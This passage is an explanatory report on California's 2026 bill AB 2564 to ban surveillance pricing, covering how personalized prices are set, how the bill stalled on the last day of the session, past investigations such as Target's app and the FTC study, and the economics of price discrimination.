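# California's AB 2564 and the attempt to ban surveillance pricing

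## What surveillance pricing is and how a price is fitted to a person

Surveillance pricing means setting or offering a price for a particular person or group based on personal data. In August 2026 Chris Ward, a Democratic California Assembly member from San Diego, was trying to pass AB 2564, a bill to ban the practice for goods sold by retailers. CBS News, in *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*, described a final push to send the bill to the governor before the legislative session ended. On 31 August, the last day, the State Senate passed the bill 22 to 14 and returned it to the Assembly, which had until midnight to accept the Senate's changes. The Assembly never voted on them, and the bill's entry in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) ends with "Concurrence in Senate amendments pending".

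### What counts as surveillance pricing

For most of history, buyers and sellers haggled. According to *AB 2564* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Ward's bill, this changed in the mid-1800s, when John Wanamaker put price tags on the goods in a Philadelphia department store, on the theory that customers would trust a price they could see. Price tags made it normal to charge all buyers the same price for the same good at the same time and place. Surveillance pricing partly brings back the older practice of charging different buyers different prices. In an example from Scientific American, a fruit seller at a bazaar in 2000 BCE would probably have charged a wealthy landowner extra. But people who haggle know that they are haggling, while an online shopper sees one price and usually can't tell whether other people see the same one.

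Definitions vary a little. The committee defines the practice by its aim, which is to match the price to the consumer's perceived willingness to pay, meaning the most that a given buyer would pay for a good. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, leaves the aim out and describes corporations offering one product to two people at two prices. The gap matters at the edges. A delivery charge that rises with distance depends on the buyer's address, yet it follows the seller's costs and has nothing to do with how badly the buyer wants the goods. (The March 2026 version of AB 2564 exempted price differences that reflect only cost.)

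The name is also disputed. Sellers usually say "personalized pricing" rather than "surveillance pricing", and so does the current leadership of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026), the two terms mostly describe the same thing.

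In the simplest form of surveillance pricing, a store's app infers from a customer's searches that there is a new baby at home and lists a thermometer at $30, while a neighbor sees the same thermometer listed at $20. Several other kinds of pricing look similar to the shopper.

Dynamic pricing changes a price for every buyer at once in response to demand, time or stock. For example, a restaurant might charge more for a burger at noon than at three o'clock, but everyone in the noon line would pay the same. In 2024 the fast-food chain Wendy's seemed to be planning this kind of pricing, but after a backlash it denied any plan for surge pricing.

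In random price variation, a seller shows shoppers different prices by chance, usually to test how they respond. *Assembly Bill 2564* (2026), a letter from the bill's co-sponsors, Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action, describes a price experiment on the grocery platform Instacart in which shoppers at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., saw the same dozen eggs at five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Such a test needs no personal data, but the March version of AB 2564 counted random variation online as surveillance pricing.

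Anyone can use an ordinary coupon, such as one that offers a second box of cereal free. Group discounts are harder to classify. A shop that takes 10% off for customers over 65 uses a fact about the person, so a literal reading of "a group, on the basis of personal data" would cover it. It differs from surveillance pricing because the shop publishes the rule and everyone who meets it gets the price. Consumer Reports sets the boundary at secret, automated targeting of narrow groups, such as "mothers of toddlers without higher education earning less than $75k". By that standard, a discount for all seniors would be acceptable, but not one limited to seniors whom an algorithm classifies as ill or wealthy.

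### From data to a price

When the Senate took up the bill on 31 August, Senator Catherine Blakespear told a hypothetical story about a new father searching online for a baby thermometer late at night (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). The example is good enough to trace how data is used to set the price a shopper sees.

The seller starts with its own records of what the father has bought, searched for and clicked on. MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025), summarizing early FTC findings, notes that even the goods shoppers leave unpurchased in an online cart are useful. Web pixels, small pieces of tracking code on the store's pages, can record a visitor's IP address (which gives a rough location), browser and language settings, how far down the page the visitor scrolls, and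 whether the mouse has highlighted a product's name. The Markup (2025), reporting on an earlier California bill, listed a phone's battery level, age and installed apps, and its owner's location, among the data a retailer might use. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, can supply much of what the seller cannot observe.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) already lets consumers see, delete and restrict the sale of their personal information, which it defines as any information that could reasonably be linked to a person or household. But the Office of Assemblymember Chris Ward argued in *Assemblymember Ward Reintroduces Legislation to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026) that no federal or state law stopped a company from using data it had collected to change its own prices.

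Companies build a profile of a person by joining records from different sources. If the same email address, loyalty number or device identifier appears in two datasets, a company can treat the matching records as belonging to one person. Consumer Reports found that one Kroger customer who asked for the data held by the supermarket chain's loyalty program received 62 pages, including inferences about the customer's family size, education, income and likelihood of going on a cruise. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Hedges (2026) described the next product companies make from this data, "signals" that predict a consumer's future needs, urgency, brand loyalty and price sensitivity. Retailers buy these signals and can use them when dealing with that consumer.

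The seller next estimates willingness to pay, which it cannot observe directly. A store knows only that one person bought at $20 and that another looked at $25 and left. So an analyst fits a statistical or machine-learning model to records of many past offers, each showing who the shopper was, what price they saw and whether they bought. For a new shopper with characteristics *x*, the model gives *q*(*p*, *x*), the estimated probability of a purchase at price *p*. The model may be a regression with five inputs or a neural network with thousands. Either way, it produces only a probability, so the father's true maximum stays unknown, and the estimate may be badly off.

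A seller who wants the most profit from this one visit uses those odds to pick the price that maximizes (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*, *x*), where *c* is what the item costs the seller. Suppose the thermometer costs the store $10 and the store is considering three prices. The probabilities below are invented.

| Price | Chance that an ordinary shopper buys | Expected profit | Chance that the late-night father buys | Expected profit |
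|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | $5.00 | 90% | $9.00 |
| $25 | 30% | $4.50 | 80% | $12.00 |
| $30 | 15% | $3.00 | 70% | $14.00 |

The store makes the most money by charging the ordinary shopper $20 and the father $30. It can charge the father more because it can tell from the data that he is in a hurry. The example doesn't assume that he is richer than anyone else.

Many sellers would tailor prices less precisely than this, sorting shoppers into segments and choosing one price or coupon for each segment. A seller can also leave its prices unchanged but vary which products each shopper sees first. The Consumer Federation of America counts showing a shopper a more expensive or cheaper version of a product, based on their willingness to pay, as surveillance pricing, even though each version has the same price for everyone.

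A seller can easily show each customer a different price on a website or in an app, because each customer has a separate screen. This is harder in a shop, where everyone in the aisle can read the same tag. Scientific American reports that Walmart's digital price tags can change within minutes, but on their own such tags allow only dynamic pricing. To offer a personal price, a physical store has to use something else, such as a phone coupon, a loyalty account at the checkout or the screen on one of Instacart's "smart carts", which display personalized ads and coupons.

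Finally, the seller records whether the father buys at $30 or closes the page, and adds the result to the data behind its next estimate. The seller needs data from different prices, because a store that has only ever charged $20 has no evidence of what its customers would do at $25. The cleanest way to get that data is an experiment that varies prices at random. Even an experiment that uses no personal data can therefore produce the records from which a seller later learns to personalize prices.

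### Selective discounts and selective increases

The store in the example can charge the father more without openly raising anybody's price. It can list the thermometer at $30 for everyone and send a $10 coupon to every shopper except him. He pays $30 and the others pay $20, as before.

A seller can charge any set of personal prices using only discounts. The seller sets the list price at the most it wants to charge anyone, then gives each shopper a discount equal to the difference between the list price and that shopper's intended price. Every buyer then pays the intended amount, and nobody pays more than the list price. A law that banned personalized increases but allowed personalized discounts would therefore do little unless something else held the list price down.

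Among supporters of AB 2564, Blakespear warned of customized prices "that can be inflated and then artificially discounted", and Consumer Reports called this a way around a ban. Retailers answered that the discounts are real. Rachel Michelin, president of the California Retailers Association, told Novak that the state should act when a company uses personal information to unfairly charge someone more, but should not make it harder to offer discounts that consumers have chosen.

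Michelin's distinction makes sense, but applying it requires knowing the uniform price the store would have charged if it did not personalize, which nobody can look up. In the table's example, if nine shoppers in ten are ordinary and one is like the father, the most profitable single price is $20. The $10 coupon then saves the ordinary shopper nothing, and the father pays $10 extra. If the ratio is four to one, the most profitable single price is $25, and the same coupon off the same list price saves the ordinary shopper $5. The coupon looks the same in both cases, and working out who gains and who loses across a whole market takes economic analysis beyond what a receipt shows.

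The equivalence has limits in practice. Shoppers who are signed out or never open the coupon see the full $30 price and may go to a competitor, so a seller with strong rivals can't inflate its list price freely. That check depends on people being able to compare prices, and Consumer Reports argues that personal discounts make comparison slower and more frustrating. Consumer Reports also suspected that the word "discount" would make personalization more acceptable, but its surveys give that idea little support. In May 2024, 66% of 2,022 US adults opposed online retailers charging different prices according to buyers' personal information. In January 2025, 72% of 2,209 adults opposed loyalty-program discounts that depend partly on online behavior. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and Consumer Reports was a sponsor of the bill.

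### What artificial intelligence adds

Much of this predates the current generation of AI. By 2012 analysts at the retailer Target had built an algorithm that estimated from shopping habits whether a customer was pregnant and allocated discounts accordingly. That same year the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office-supply chain Staples varied its online prices by the shopper's estimated location, apparently charging less to people near a competitor's store. Such a rule requires only location data and a simple program. The advertising industry had meanwhile developed most of the other technology needed to personalize prices. In January 2025 the FTC pointed out that the data sources and targeting methods used to serve ads can also be used to set prices.

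Newer systems can infer more about a shopper from less data, and they work faster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that once a company adds data to an existing dossier, AI tools can infer sensitive details of someone's life, even if the added data has little personal content. A profile that updates in real time allows a price to respond to what the shopper did a minute ago, whereas an older system might have waited for the next coupon mailing. These are claims about what the tools can do, and it is much less certain how widely retailers use them to set prices. The March definition in AB 2564 covered customized prices regardless of the kind of software that set them, so the bill did not depend on how common these tools were.

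### How a bill passes in California

The California Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains that a bill starts in its author's house, where it goes to a policy committee for its subject and, if it would cost the state money, also to a fiscal committee. A committee can pass the bill, amend it, hold it or vote it down. If the committees pass the bill, the full house votes on it after a third reading. The process then repeats in the other house.

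To pass either house, an ordinary bill needs a majority of all seats, which is 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) records that AB 2564 first passed the Assembly in May with 42 votes, one more than it needed. Another 21 members voted against it, and 17 did not vote.

If the second house amends a bill, the first house must accept the amendments in a concurrence vote. For an ordinary Assembly bill this again takes 41 votes, the number listed beside bills awaiting concurrence in the California State Assembly's *Unfinished Business* (2026). If the first house refuses, three senators and three Assembly members meet in a conference committee, and both houses must approve any compromise. Only a text that both houses have approved goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. *California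 lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (Fenzi, 2026) reported passage on 1 September because each house had passed a version of AB 2564, but the governor had no bill to sign because the Assembly had not accepted the Senate's version.

Time is the other constraint, because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session. The California State Legislature's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) set 21 August as the last day for amending bills on the floor and 31 August as the last day for either house to pass them. In mid-August more than 1,200 bills were still pending, according to Gonsalves & Son's *Legislative update from Sacramento* (2026). Bills left unfinished at the end of the session do not carry over, so a legislator who wants to revive the ban has to introduce a new bill in the session that convenes on 7 December 2026.

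## What tests and investigations had found by early 2025

In the spring of 2026, two Assembly committees published analyses of AB 2564, and both supported the case for a ban with examples from journalists, academics and the FTC. Apart from the Instacart price tests, the examples date from January 2025 or earlier. None of these older examples quite shows a company studying one shopper and quoting that shopper a higher price, which is probably how most people picture surveillance pricing. The committees also sometimes claimed more than the original investigators had found.

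### Orbitz and Mac users

In 2012 the travel site Orbitz confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that it was experimenting with showing different hotels to Mac and Windows users. Its analysts had found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night, when the site's average booking was around $100, and were 40% more likely to book a four- or five-star hotel. Mattioli's *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* reported the results of the newspaper's own searches on both kinds of computer. The results were identical for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston. For New York, the Mac search turned up more expensive hotels, but only after the first 20. On the Mac, the first page of results was about 11% more expensive for Miami Beach and 13% more expensive for Baton Rouge.

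The newspaper documented steering, in which a seller changes which products a shopper sees first. Orbitz said it never showed the same room to different users at different prices, and the newspaper did not find otherwise. Orbitz also considered a visitor's location, booking history and route to the site. For example, it assumed that people who arrived from Kayak, a price-comparison site, were more sensitive to price than people who came from TripAdvisor.

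A few searches in a few cities cannot show whether Orbitz's steering made anyone pay more. Mac users already chose more expensive hotels before Orbitz changed its rankings, and anyone could sort the list by price.

### Princeton Review's ZIP codes

In 2015 Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, looked for hotel prices that changed with the customer's location. He found little, so he turned to websites that ask for a ZIP code before they quote a price. One was The Princeton Review, which sold online SAT tutoring. After Haigh's group posted its computer code online, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica collected the prices for every US ZIP code. The top package cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400, depending on the area.

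In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin matched these prices to census data for 26,892 areas. Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as everyone else to live in an area with one of the higher prices. Residents of high-income areas were also about twice as likely as others to face a higher price, but income alone does not explain the gap. When the reporters split the areas at the national median income, the ratio for Asian residents was 2.2 in the poorer areas and 1.4 in the richer ones. Leaving out New York, where the whole metropolitan area had the top price, made no significant difference.

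The Princeton Review replied that its prices were based on its costs and local competition, and that its tutors usually lived in the same areas as their students. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* called the effect on Asian customers unexpected. It also pointed out that the company's system used large pricing regions, some spanning several states, unlike systems that respond to each visitor. Nothing in the data suggests that the company looked at anyone's race.

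The reporters had no customer records either. The 1.8 figure describes where people live, but *Surveillance pricing* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2564, applied it to "Asian customers". ProPublica's own article sometimes did the same.

Pricing by area can also hurt poorer people. When Staples varied its online prices by distance from a rival's store, shoppers in lower-income ZIP codes saw the higher prices, apparently by accident.

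### Target's app

Miranda Artz, a Target customer, bought an electric shaver in a store for $99.99, walked out to her car and saw it on Target's app for $69.99. When she went back inside, the app showed $99.99 again. Back at the car, the price dropped again, and she took a screenshot and got the lower price.

Her complaint led to *The Target app price switch*, a two-month investigation by the Minnesota television station KARE 11. Reporters picked ten products at random and compared the app's prices at the back of the parking lot with those inside the store. Four prices were higher inside: an Apple Watch band by $2, a Shark vacuum by $40, a Graco child car seat by $72 and a Dyson vacuum by $148. The same test at Macy's, Best Buy and Walmart found no changes.

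Of all the cases, this one offers the clearest evidence of what caused a price to change. The phone and the product stayed the same, and by Artz's account the price changed each time she moved between the store and her car. Target did not dispute this, and said that the app showed in-store prices in the store and online prices elsewhere, and that it would match the lower one.

The motive is less clear. George John, a marketing professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the app was charging more to people who had shown their commitment by coming to the store. Target said it had two price lists and the app showed whichever one applied. Either explanation would produce the same result, so the test cannot show which is correct. Either would also require only the phone's location. The reporters did not check whether two shoppers in the same aisle saw different prices.

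A later comparison by Business Insider, which Pulse Ghana carried, found much smaller gaps. A toy cost $7.50 more in the store, a bottle of Listerine cost 20 cents less, and the prices of a Shark vacuum and a Graco car seat did not change. After the original broadcast, Target labeled every price in the app "online" or "in-store", but KARE 11 reported that some prices would still switch.

A San Diego deputy district attorney told KARE 11 that his office had begun investigating after seeing the story, according to Legal Reader. Four years later, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) described the outcome as a $5 million settlement between San Diego County and Target over the use of location data to raise online prices.

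The case against Target covered more than location-based pricing. The district attorneys of seven counties, including San Diego, brought it, and a court in Sonoma County issued the judgment on 4 March 2022. The judgment is attached to *Settlement* (2022), a notice from the CDFA Division of Measurement Standards to California's weights-and-measures officials. Target admitted no violation, and the district attorneys split the $5 million in civil penalties equally. Most of the judgment concerns checkout prices that were higher than the advertised ones, and it requires each California store to audit at least 400 items a week. One clause bars Target from using geofencing, which triggers a response when a phone crosses a set boundary, to raise an online price or switch it to the store price based solely on the user's location. Another clause requires clear disclosure when online and store prices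 may differ.

The Ventura County District Attorney's *Target Corporation to Pay $5 Million in Price Accuracy Settlement* (2022) also put checkout overcharging first. Target blamed most of the problems on promotional signs that staff had not taken down after a sale, according to the Star Tribune's *Target pays $5 million in settlement over pricing accuracy allegations* (2022). The judgment does not divide the penalty between the app and checkout claims, so the $5 million is a poor measure of how seriously the court took location-based pricing.

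### Uber and Lyft

In a 2021 study, Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan of George Washington University examined Uber and Lyft fares by neighborhood. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they found higher average fares for pickups and drop-offs in mostly non-white neighborhoods and in poorer ones. Scarce drivers or high demand could raise a neighborhood's average fare without any use of riders' personal data. The committee accepted that market forces might explain the gap, since the companies do not reveal how they set fares. A neighborhood average also cannot show whether two people requesting the same trip would get different prices.

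In 2024, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that co-sponsored Ward's 2025 bill, had two people request the same route from the same company at the same time. Their fares differed by $5 on Lyft and $1 on Uber. The group presented this as an example of surveillance pricing but conceded in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear* that the reason was unclear. With so few rides, the cause could have been a promotion, a random price test or a change in which driver was nearest. *Consumer Alert Details Uber Example of Surveillance Pricing* describes the group's later comparison of two Uber fares from the Chicago suburbs to the airport, which differed by just over a dollar.

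In June 2026 Consumer Reports (2026) published a larger test in which volunteers checked the same routes at the same time. The median gap between the highest and lowest clusters of prices was 50%, according to the Miami Herald. Consumer Reports also said it believed some of the advertised discounts were fake. Uber replied that the test ignored how far a driver must travel to reach the rider, and denied that it personalizes fares. Lyft said that dozens of people checking one route at once could have pushed up the price themselves, which WSOC-TV reported as an "observer effect". Having more testers makes a fluke less likely, but only the companies have the records that would show what caused the price differences.

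### SFGate's hotel search

In January 2025 the San Francisco news site SFGate published a test of hotel-booking websites. Its reporter searched for a Manhattan hotel room on a specific date while varying his operating system, browser, cookies and IP address. When he replaced his Bay Area IP address with one in Phoenix or Kansas City, the price fell by more than $200 a night in one instance and by more than $511 in another. Starkov (2025), writing for the hotel trade, responded by asking whether pricing by a guest's location was a workable strategy.

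Changing one setting at a time is a better design than comparing two strangers' phones, and here it suggests that location affected the price. But each of the two large drops was seen only once, which shows how big a gap can be but gives little evidence of how often one appears. Hotel rates also change during the day, so a convincing test would repeat each search many times and include pairs of searches with identical settings to measure how much prices vary when no setting changes. The Judiciary Committee cited SFGate as having "confirmed" that major booking sites charged Bay Area consumers up to $500 more, but one room in one city is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

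### The FTC's study of pricing companies

The FTC could demand documents that reporters could not get, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions even when it has no enforcement case against them. In July 2024 the commissioners voted unanimously to study surveillance pricing and sent orders to eight intermediaries, companies that sell pricing and customer-profiling tools to other businesses.

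FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025, after analyzing documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, the consulting firms Accenture and McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. The staff sorted the tools into those that recommend prices, those that divide consumers into segments, and those that rank products in search results (FTC, 2025). The tools also differed in how closely they targeted people. Some used total sales of a product such as eggs to set prices for a group of stores. Others tracked one person's browsing and purchases in real time to determine whether to offer that person a promotion.

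A pharmacy, for instance, could send discount codes to infrequent buyers but not to regular customers, because it expects the regulars to buy anyway. This is the same kind of selective discount as in the thermometer example, with regular customers paying full price.

The pharmacy is hypothetical, like every other example in the findings. The commission may publish what companies hand over in such a study only in aggregated or anonymized form, so the public learned what the tools could do but not how any named retailer had used them. *Will This Be on the Exam* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, remarked on the "solely hypothetical use cases". One of them resembles Blakespear's thermometer, but in the staff's version the store shows a new parent more expensive thermometers on the first page of results. That is closer to what Orbitz did than to charging two people different prices for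 the same thermometer.

Lawmakers often repeated two numbers from the findings, and both need correcting.

FTC staff asked the intermediaries for lists of their clients and found that the companies together worked with at least 250 businesses. The privacy committee wrote that at least 250 businesses "have adopted technologies capable of implementing surveillance pricing", and the Judiciary Committee put the number at "over 250". But the figure counts clients of the companies studied, and nobody has published how many of them personalize prices. Some of those clients sell only to other businesses, some of the tools set prices for whole stores without using data about individuals, and some intermediaries denied that their tools set individual prices at all.

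The other is a gain in revenue. The privacy committee wrote that businesses using surveillance pricing had already seen revenue rise by 1% to 5%. The staff reported that several intermediaries said their tools supported revenue growth of 2% to 5%, and that several claimed margin increases of 1% to 4%. The committee's range appears to merge these two, but revenue and margin are different measures. A margin is the gap between price and cost, usually as a share of the price, and a company can widen it by cutting costs without selling more or raising prices. Both of the staff's ranges also came from companies describing their own products. The staff did not measure the gains or separate the effect of personal data from that of automated pricing in general.

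Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further than the staff, saying in the agency's press release that the findings showed that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The staff had written that they were still working out how the tools affected prices.

The commission voted 3 to 2 to let the staff publish. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the Democratic majority was rushing out early impressions just before President Trump took office. He had voted to open the study and did not argue that the practice was rare or harmless. He wanted a final report based on facts instead of hypothetical cases, and warned that early releases could make companies less willing to cooperate.

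Ferguson became chair three days later, which meant he could deliver that report. In July 2026 the FTC still described the study as "underway" on its website, although it had by then issued a draft policy on the subject.

### How common is it?

Nobody outside the companies knows how common surveillance pricing is, and the privacy committee called its extent uncertain. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group that opposed AB 2564, told the committee there was "no conclusive evidence" that companies use personal data to charge individual consumers more. It argued that businesses overwhelmingly use the data to offer discounts, because a shopper who sees an inflated price can quickly find a better one on a phone.

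Here is how the cases bear on that claim.

| Case | What the price or offer varied with | Type of case | What was for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitz | Type of computer, among other signals | Steering | Hotel rooms |
| Princeton Review | ZIP code | Location | Tutoring |
| Target | Whether the phone was at the store | Location | Goods |
| George Washington University | Neighborhood | Unexplained difference | Rides |
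| Consumer Watchdog | Unknown | Unexplained difference | Rides |
| SFGate | IP address | Location | Hotel rooms |

If "personal data" means a profile of one shopper's habits or income, the table has no case in which a seller used it to set a price. Orbitz comes closest, but it used visitors' booking histories only to rank hotels. On that narrow reading, Chamber of Progress is right about these cases. The tests that found nothing, such as those of the Macy's, Best Buy and Walmart apps and Haigh's first search for hotel prices, also count in its favor.

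California's privacy act defines personal information more broadly, to include IP addresses and geolocation, so the Target and SFGate cases involve personal data even though neither seller needed to know much about the shopper. Target admitted that its app showed higher prices based on that data. Under this definition, there is good evidence that personal data was used to raise prices, though the increases applied to everyone who brought a phone into the store with the app's location setting on, and Target offered to match the lower price.

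KARE 11's test also weakens the argument that shoppers can easily compare prices. A Google search listed an iPhone case at $14.99, but when the reporters tapped the result inside a store, the phone opened Target's app, which showed the in-store price of $19.99.

Nor does evidence of discounts show that nobody pays more, as the pharmacy example illustrates.

The lack of evidence does little to support either side, because outsiders can see prices but not the data used to set them. An outside test can show that a price changed with a phone's location, but it is much harder to show from outside that a price rose because a model had classified someone as a tired parent. The FTC could have checked this in company records, but two years after opening its study it had published no such check.

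The evidence is thinnest for retail goods, the only purchases AB 2564 would have covered. Five of the six cases in the table concern hotels, tutoring or rides. Most other findings on goods, such as those on Staples, also involve location. The FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, a staff review of public sources that was separate from the study, cited research showing that online grocers vary prices by delivery ZIP code and change them several times a day. Because the ban was limited to goods, it would not have applied to the fares and hotel rates that lawmakers used as examples.

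## What economics says about who gains and who loses

When a store charges people different prices for the same good, shoppers as a group may or may not be worse off, depending on what the store would have charged everyone otherwise. Economists call this practice price discrimination, and they have argued about its effects since at least 1920, when Arthur Pigou published the founding work on the subject.

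### One seller and five buyers

Suppose five people would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for a good that costs its only seller $1 per unit to supply. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $6. Three people buy, and the seller makes $5 on each, or $15 in all. At $8 it would sell two and make $14, and at $4 it would sell four and make $12.

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay, added up over all buyers. If three buyers would have paid $10, $8 and $6 for a product priced at $6, they gain $4, $2 and nothing, so consumer surplus is $6.

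Now suppose the seller knows what each person would pay and charges exactly that, which economists call perfect price discrimination. It sells to all five and makes $25, and consumer surplus falls to zero. Two people who previously went without the good now buy it, but they pay as much as it is worth to them, so they are no better off.

Real data is less precise. If the seller can only tell the two buyers willing to pay the most from the other three, its best prices are $8 for those two and $4 for the rest.

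| Most the buyer would pay | Uniform price | Two groups | Perfect price discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Pays $6 | Pays $8 | Pays $10 |
| $8 | Pays $6 | Pays $8 | Pays $8 |
| $6 | Pays $6 | Pays $4 | Pays $6 |
| $4 | Does not buy | Pays $4 | Pays $4 |
| $2 | Does not buy | Does not buy | Pays $2 |
| **Seller's profit** | $15 | $20 | $25 |
| **Consumer surplus** | $6 | $4 | $0 |

With two groups, two people pay $2 more than under the uniform price, one pays $2 less, and one person who could not buy before now does. Profit and consumer surplus together rise from $21 to $24, and then to $25 with perfect information. Economists will like this trend if they care about the total, but not if they care about buyers.

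### When more data helps buyers

Buyers as a group don't always lose when the seller learns more, as they did in that example. With ten buyers of each kind, 50 in all, the seller's best uniform price is still $6, which gives a profit of $150 and a consumer surplus of $60. The seller then buys a list of 22 of these buyers: all ten of the $4 buyers, plus four each of the $10, $8 and $6 buyers. Because ten people on the list won't pay more than $4, the best price for this group is now $4, which gives a profit of $66, compared with $60 at the old price. The best price for the other 28 is still $6.

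The seller's profit rises to $156 and consumer surplus to $84. Ten more people buy, twelve people pay $2 less, and nobody pays more.

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows that, with one seller, the outcome depends on how the data sorts buyers into groups. Any combination of consumer surplus and profit is possible if consumer surplus is at least zero, the seller earns at least its uniform-price profit, and the two together do not exceed the most surplus that trade could produce. In a large market with the same mix of buyers as the example, consumer surplus could be anywhere from zero to $2 per buyer, compared with $1.20 under the uniform price.

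This result shows what is possible, but sellers don't choose their data to benefit buyers. The list in the example helps buyers only because it mixes the $10 buyers with others. A seller who could pick out the $10 buyers would charge them more.

*Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) examines when additional data always hurts buyers, whatever the firm already knows. This matters for legislation because regulators can rarely see what a firm does with data once it has it. In the paper's model, a seller can learn what type of customer it faces but never exactly what that person would pay. More data is guaranteed to hurt buyers only under narrow conditions, including that the types of customer don't differ too much from one another. But in one standard family of markets, where buyers' valuations follow something like a bell curve and the types differ only by a shift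 or a change of scale, every additional piece of data reduces both consumer surplus and total surplus.

Price discrimination can lower total welfare by sending goods to people who value them less. In the simplest textbook case, with straight-line demand, the seller's average price and total sales stay the same under price discrimination, but some people who value the good highly buy less of it and people who value it less buy more. According to *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025), a ban in this setting lowers the firm's profit but raises both consumer surplus and total welfare. The result also holds when spillovers are small, meaning that one person's purchase does little to make the product more useful to others, which is more true of eggs than of a messaging app. But in this case everyone keeps buying when the price becomes uniform, whereas in the example a ban would leave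 the $4 buyers with nothing. *Personalised Pricing* (2025), a review of this literature, concludes that price discrimination has to bring in a significant number of new buyers to raise total welfare, and that finer targeting generally shifts welfare from consumers to sellers.

### Two studies with real customers

The most detailed field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, a website that helps employers find job candidates and charged small firms $99 a month in 2015. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra worked with the company to quote each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced sign-ups by only about a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than it could.

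Dubé and Misra then estimated how each firm would respond to a price, using only what it had entered on the registration form, such as its state, the kind of job and the benefits offered. They calculated that the most profitable uniform price was $327, and that the most profitable personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

Compared with charging everyone $327, the personal prices would have raised profit by 19% and reduced consumer surplus by 25%. Yet 63% of the firms would have been offered a price below $327. Those charged more were typically larger firms with full-time jobs and good benefits, and together they would have lost more than the others gained. With prices capped at $499, the most ZipRecruiter's managers were willing to charge, profit would have risen by about 8% and consumer surplus would have fallen by 2%.

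A second experiment tested these predictions on about 5,300 new small firms. ZipRecruiter charged some $99, some $249 and the rest a personal price of up to $499. It earned an average of $22.57 per prospective customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Personal prices brought in about 10% more than the $249 price, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The surplus figures are estimates from a demand model, since nobody can observe the most a customer would have paid, but the model predicted sign-ups in the second experiment well.

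The 63% figure, which opponents of bans often cite, counts everyone who saw a price, though only about one in eight of them would have subscribed under either system. It also depends on comparing personal prices with $327, a price ZipRecruiter never charged everyone. All the personal prices in the calculation were above the $99 that firms had been paying. After the first experiment, the company raised its price for everyone to $249. Compared with that price, the capped personal prices reduced consumer surplus by about 11%.

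The experiment, however, gives little support to the idea that sellers can take all of the consumer surplus. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called surveillance pricing "an example of perfect price discrimination", in which that surplus disappears. ZipRecruiter's personal prices, using all the available data, would have earned only 30% of the profit from perfect price discrimination. More data was not always worse for buyers. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of the registration data, and some of the narrower ones left buyers with less surplus than the full set did, though all 62 left them with less than the uniform price did.

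*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes a study by Nicholas Buchholz and four co-authors that found a similar pattern in Prague taxi rides. They used 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, an app where taxi drivers bid for each ride, to estimate how much each rider cared about price and waiting time, and then simulated other ways of setting fares. A platform with personal prices would earn about 8% more than one that sets a single price for each trip. Riders' overall surplus would be 2% to 3% lower, though about 62.5% of riders would gain. Surplus would nearly triple for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and fall by about half for the least sensitive.

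Buchholz and his colleagues attribute more of the harm to riders to market power than to data. In their simulation, replacing drivers' bids with a single price set by the platform reduced riders' surplus by a third, far more than the later move to personal prices did. They also found that charging everyone more for a faster pickup captured most of the benefit of personalizing prices by riders' patience, without using anyone's history.

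### What rivals change

A competitor can reverse the result, but ZipRecruiter did not expect competitors to react to its prices, and the taxi simulation included no rival platform.

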